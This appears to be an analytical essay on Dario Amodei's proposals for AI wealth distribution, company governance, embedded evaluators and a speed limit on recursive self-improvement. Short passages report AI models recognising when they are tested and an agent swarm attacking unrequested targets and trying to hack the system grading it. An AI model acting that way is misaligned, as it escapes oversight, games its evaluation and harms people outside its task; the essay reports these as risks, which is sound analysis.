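Amodei also describes a more direct route, in which a few people become so rich that they effectively control government policy. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, had a fortune worth about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion. In January Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion, or 2.3% of GDP.

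These percentages compare a stock of wealth with a yearly flow of output. Amodei says so in a footnote and defends the ratio as a reasonable benchmark, because a nation's total wealth is harder to measure. The ratio makes the fortunes look large. American households owned roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, so Musk had about 0.4% of their wealth. The ratio still works for comparing him with Rockefeller if total wealth was a similar multiple of GDP in both periods.

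For the future, Amodei imagines AI companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year. He starts from the value of all labour, about $60 trillion a year, which must be a world figure because it is twice American GDP. A company might supply the same labour at 20% of the human cost and win 25% of the market:

$60 trillion × 20% × 25% = $3 trillion a year

Employers now pay people $15 trillion for a quarter of the work in this market, so this one company would be doing far more than entry-level office jobs. Amodei notes that lower prices would probably increase demand and therefore revenue. But competition could just as easily reduce revenue. If rivals pushed the price down to 5% of the human cost, the same market share would bring in $750 billion, and customers would keep more of the gain.

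He values such a company at about $30 trillion, ten times its revenue. Someone who owned a tenth of it would have $3 trillion, or about 10% of current US GDP. By this estimate, trillion-dollar fortunes are possible if AI does much of the world's work and a few companies keep their prices well above their costs.

Anthropic's staff have already become very rich. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner, who found that about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the company's first day of trading, 19 November 2026. That was slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households, some 45 million families. Part of the contrast comes from how little those families own after debts.

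Wealth on this scale doesn't prove control over policy. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic despite the company's great wealth. Amodei points out that datacentre spending now supplies a substantial part of American growth, that technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government, and that the government supports extreme opposition to AI regulation. This shows that the companies and the government have strong reasons to please each other, but not which of them controls policy.

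### Who would put the remedies in place

Several of Amodei's remedies need no new law. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use its models, so that policymakers can see displacement early. AI companies can encourage customers to use AI to get more done with the same staff rather than to cut staff, though he expects the market to produce both in the end. Employers can move people to new roles, and very rich employers might eventually pay staff who no longer produce anything of economic value.

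He also wants the wealthy to give much more away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares worth billions, which the company has promised to match. If they keep these pledges, a small group will give up a great deal of money. But donors usually choose what their money is for, so philanthropy can reduce inequality of wealth while still letting a few people decide what everyone else receives. Amodei says those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well, but he offers no pledge to do so.

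He accepts that a problem this large needs government, and in January he proposed progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. In June Amodei divided the response into two stages:

- To slow displacement, governments could offer wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. They could also give tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs, pay for training, and help match workers to vacancies.
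- If demand for labour fell permanently, they could pay a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Universal capital accounts, which give everyone some investments of their own, are another option.

Amodei had previously been less enthusiastic about basic income. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO says a universal basic income isn't enough* quotes him calling it "better than nothing" but "kind of dystopian" if a few people make trillions and the government hands the money out. He would prefer a world in which everyone can contribute.

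Governments would have to change what they tax. McCrory pointed out at Harvard that the United States and many other countries mainly tax labour, which receives about 60 cents of every dollar of income. In Anthropic's extreme case, labour's share falls by about 15 cents. A government that replaced the lost revenue with taxes on AI companies could afford a basic income, but it would then depend on those companies much as an oil state depends on oil.

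These public remedies need lawmakers who will act against the interests of very rich people, and Amodei expects ordinary citizens to lose the influence that would make lawmakers do so. That loss would also weaken his warning to billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". The threat works only while the public has the power to impose a tax. If AI had already ended the need for people's work and obedience, billionaires would have much less reason to worry about a mob.

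The remedies therefore have to come early, while workers are still needed, and be hard to reverse. Capital accounts are probably harder to reverse than basic income, because people tend to defend property they already hold, while a legislature can cut next year's payments. But the safety of that property still depends on the courts.

There is little sign of early action. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the disruption, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) said the new fortunes would give the industry "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable".

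Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would try to preserve workers' leverage. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers compete for them. This addresses Amodei's political worry more directly than cash payments do, provided the work is really needed. If AI could do those jobs as well, the wages would in effect be a basic income, and a government could stop paying them just as easily.

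Amodei calls the January proposals ways to buy time. He hopes that by the time AI can do everything, it will also help people redesign markets to work for everyone.

### An economy run by AI

Amodei had speculated about such a redesign in 2024. He thought comparative advantage would keep people economically relevant for a while, but that AI would eventually become so cheap and effective that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", a line Lockwood quotes. He suggested that a large basic income might be a small part of the answer. Another possibility was a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, with those judgements ultimately derived from human values. He offered this as one idea among several and said that all of them had many possible problems.

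Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, objects in *All Watched Over* (2026) that this would make AI a parent who provides for people and decides how to reward them. He thinks such a parent looks much like a benevolent dictator. He acknowledges that Amodei was uncertain, but argues that no single party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character can never replace the democratic process.

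The objection is strong because good values don't give people a way to change a decision they dislike. Under a basic income, voters can at least try to elect a government that will pay more. Amodei's sketch includes no comparable way for people to overrule the AI systems. It is also hard to reconcile with his doubt, in the same essay, that governments should hand economic policy to AI. In November 2026, AI leaders began to argue publicly about handing decisions to AI.

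Barak's alternative is to spread control of AI widely, as the personal computer did with computing in the 1970s. He admits that the trend is in the other direction, because more capable models need larger and more expensive datacentres, and a few owners might capture all the value they create. But he argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. The public would need to keep enough influence to make that choice, as it would to secure the taxes Amodei proposes.

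## Who checks the AI companies, and how far Amodei trusts institutions

AI companies already make decisions that affect everyone. In November 2025 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," he answered, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with so few people making these decisions. Two months later he wrote that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state, and that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough to govern them.

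Other leaders at Anthropic had already argued this. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder, told the United Nations Security Council that governments couldn't leave the development of AI to a few firms competing in a market, and that governments needed the expertise to test the systems themselves.

### Norms, promises and laws

Amodei has considerable faith in norms among AI companies because they compete for the same researchers and care what those researchers think. He is less hopeful about states, and admits that politics has turned against international norms like the taboo he wants on AI-powered repression. Disapproval also evidently does not deter governments that already repress their people.

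Amodei calls voluntary action by companies a "no-brainer". They could promise, for example, not to stockpile military hardware, not to use their products as propaganda, and not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. But one of his examples shows how such promises can fail. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models, they add close to 5% to the running cost. A competitor that drops its classifiers saves that money. Amodei concedes that no company can solve this alone.

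This is why he ends up relying on law. On the danger of AI escaping human control, he wrote in January 2026 that "the only solution is legislation". He was still wary of it, because laws burden people who doubt the danger and may be right, and because detailed rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic had learned about the second problem from its own voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, where lines that seemed important to draw in advance later looked silly.

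### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its stated mission. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In 2023 it received a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and a majority of them within four years.

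Anthropic doesn't expect its trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their main power is over who sits on the board. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority grows over time and that the provision protects shareholders against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the provision as a reason to doubt that the Trust could ever act against the largest shareholders.

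Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus made it clearer who those shareholders would be. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders, including Amodei.

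The trustees own no shares in the company and may well make better decisions about safety as a result, but the public has no more say over them than over Amodei. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees elect their own successors.

### Evaluators inside the company

Trustees and governments can only act on what they know, and most of what matters happens inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Tests of a finished model can miss a great deal, partly because the model may be able to tell that it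 is being tested. Amodei had written in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could.

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Six METR staff have this access, according to the company's October announcement, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lawmakers would need that kind of figure to set a limit on the speed of AI development.

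In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. The money for AI-industry salaries would probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic, while evaluators earning a fifth as much as the person at the next desk would eventually apply for that person's job. He expects an outcome like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. The field is small. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the Trust's first five trustees.

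Karpf is right that Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement at any time. Amodei responds by asking governments to require evaluators at every leading company. A law could stop a company from dismissing the evaluators, but it would also have to specify who pays them.

### From transparency to speed limits

In 2025 Amodei had asked for much less. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York, and later in Illinois, that require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei said that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take. He argued that detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas transparency would produce the evidence for better laws.

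By June he thought this evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was so good at finding ways into computer systems that he considered it a danger to banks and infrastructure. He wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism, which the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had shown to be a practical concern.

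A power to block releases does little about a model that a company uses only internally, and by September Amodei was most worried about internal use. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

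In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement
- pacing the frontier, which means giving companies enough time to make their models safe before moving on, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so

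Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with two further conditions: individual states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times links this gap to investor pressure.

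A waiting period limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one. A 14-day wait allows this at most 26 times a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait allows it four to six times. A 14-day wait slows a company very little while each generation takes months to build. It would matter much more if the cycle shrank to a few weeks, which is the runaway process Amodei wants to prevent.

Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. More than 100 staff moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

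### What changed after January 2026

In January Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was so simple and the rewards so enormous that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought only a "slight moderation" was possible, in which export controls delayed the autocracies by a few years and the democracies used some of that lead to be careful.

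By September he was more worried about the danger and thought extra time would be more useful. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The change is less of a reversal than it looks, because he had said in January that stronger evidence of danger would justify much stronger action.

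Slowing down had also become more politically realistic. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September plan, and a White House accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Amodei still fears rivals, rejects a pause and relies on export controls. The larger slowdown he wants depends on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not pace itself alone. The delays announced in November go slightly beyond that.

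Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Amodei is asking Congress to limit a process that his company has told investors it depends on.

### Oversight by several governments

A U.S. law would still leave one government in charge, and Amodei thinks a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. In September, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments". When she asked whether that meant handing over the company, he said he didn't know about handing it over, but suggested "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments.

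Joint oversight would make it harder for one leader to seize control of AI, because several governments would have to agree. Amodei wants the use of a drone army to require more people's agreement for the same reason. But governments that must agree act slowly. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points out that Amodei called this "the work of years" while expecting that powerful AI might arrive within a year.

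Lovely found the same problem in a February interview, where Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. Speed is a fair concern, but it comes up every time someone proposes giving the public a say, and it will become more pressing if AI keeps accelerating.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

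On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. By her account, the reasoning was that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

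Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had recently spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic.

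Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he refused to trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if one central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

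He then distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects the second kind to save lives, but would slow or stop it where it destroyed jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since an AI can make a life-critical decision within rules that people have set. The economy he sketched in 2024 fits it badly, because AI systems would decide what to reward people for, and deciding how a whole society shares its resources is a large part of governing.

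The distinction is clear for cars but much less so for public administration, because governments do most of their work through small tasks. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian programme called Robodebt used software to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes from their yearly tax records. If the estimate exceeded someone's reported income, the government demanded money back. The method was unlawful, and the government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The calculation had in effect made it policy that people must disprove such debts, though Parliament had never voted for this.

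Robodebt used one simple calculation, and the public could eventually see which officials had approved it. With AI, one system might read applications, another might choose whom to investigate, and others might answer appeals and advise the minister on next year's budget. Each system would only complete its own task, but together they would largely decide who gets help.

Amodei's distinction works in this case only if people apply it to the combined effect of all the systems. Elected officials would have to understand that effect and be able to change it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If he is right, officials could keep their formal authority without knowing what to change.

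Amodei already accepts that individual tasks in AI research can add up to something larger. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Writing each piece is only a task, but he wants a speed limit because together these tasks could become AI building its own successors. He has set less precise limits for government, where he thinks AI should assist judges without replacing them and should not take over economic policy.

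### Whether anyone agreed to this

Lovely, a journalist, thinks Amodei should start with whether to build AI at all. If AI will be as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate democratic process would decide that first. Instead, Lovely argues, companies ask people how they would adjust a technology that is coming anyway. Anthropic once helped gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow, but the company decided what to do with the answers. Lovely doubts that any public would vote for a general substitute for its own labour. The philosopher Émile Torres objects that companies whose own leaders say AI could be catastrophic are imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it.

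Lovely's demand becomes more reasonable the more seriously one takes Amodei's warnings. Democracies don't normally vote on inventions such as the car or the internet in advance, but voters can elect governments that restrict a technology once they have seen what it does. That works only if the damage is reversible. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like cars and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which no democracy lets a private company produce without permission.

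Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Some of the proposals don't fit this complaint well. The California and New York laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to its small competitors. The lawsuits and stricter state laws that Amodei wants to keep possible could hurt Anthropic as much as they could hurt any other company. The waiting period is better evidence for Karpf, because the one Anthropic adopted is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends.

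Amodei answers the charge of acting without permission by arguing that others would build powerful AI anyway, so the useful question is how they build it. He thinks a careful leader can raise everyone's standards, which he calls a "race to the top". His main example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Within days of his September essay, OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, which fits this account.

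Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Nobody can tell from the record which effect is larger, because nobody can check what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

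Lovely's objection would stand even if the race to the top worked perfectly. Anthropic might make AI safer for everyone and still have no right to take the risk on their behalf. Any AI company can say that its rivals would go ahead without it. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Anthropic would decide whether that had happened. Evaluators could publish a warning, and trustees could replace directors unless the founders and employees overruled the trustees. The law that would let the American government block a dangerous model is still a proposal.
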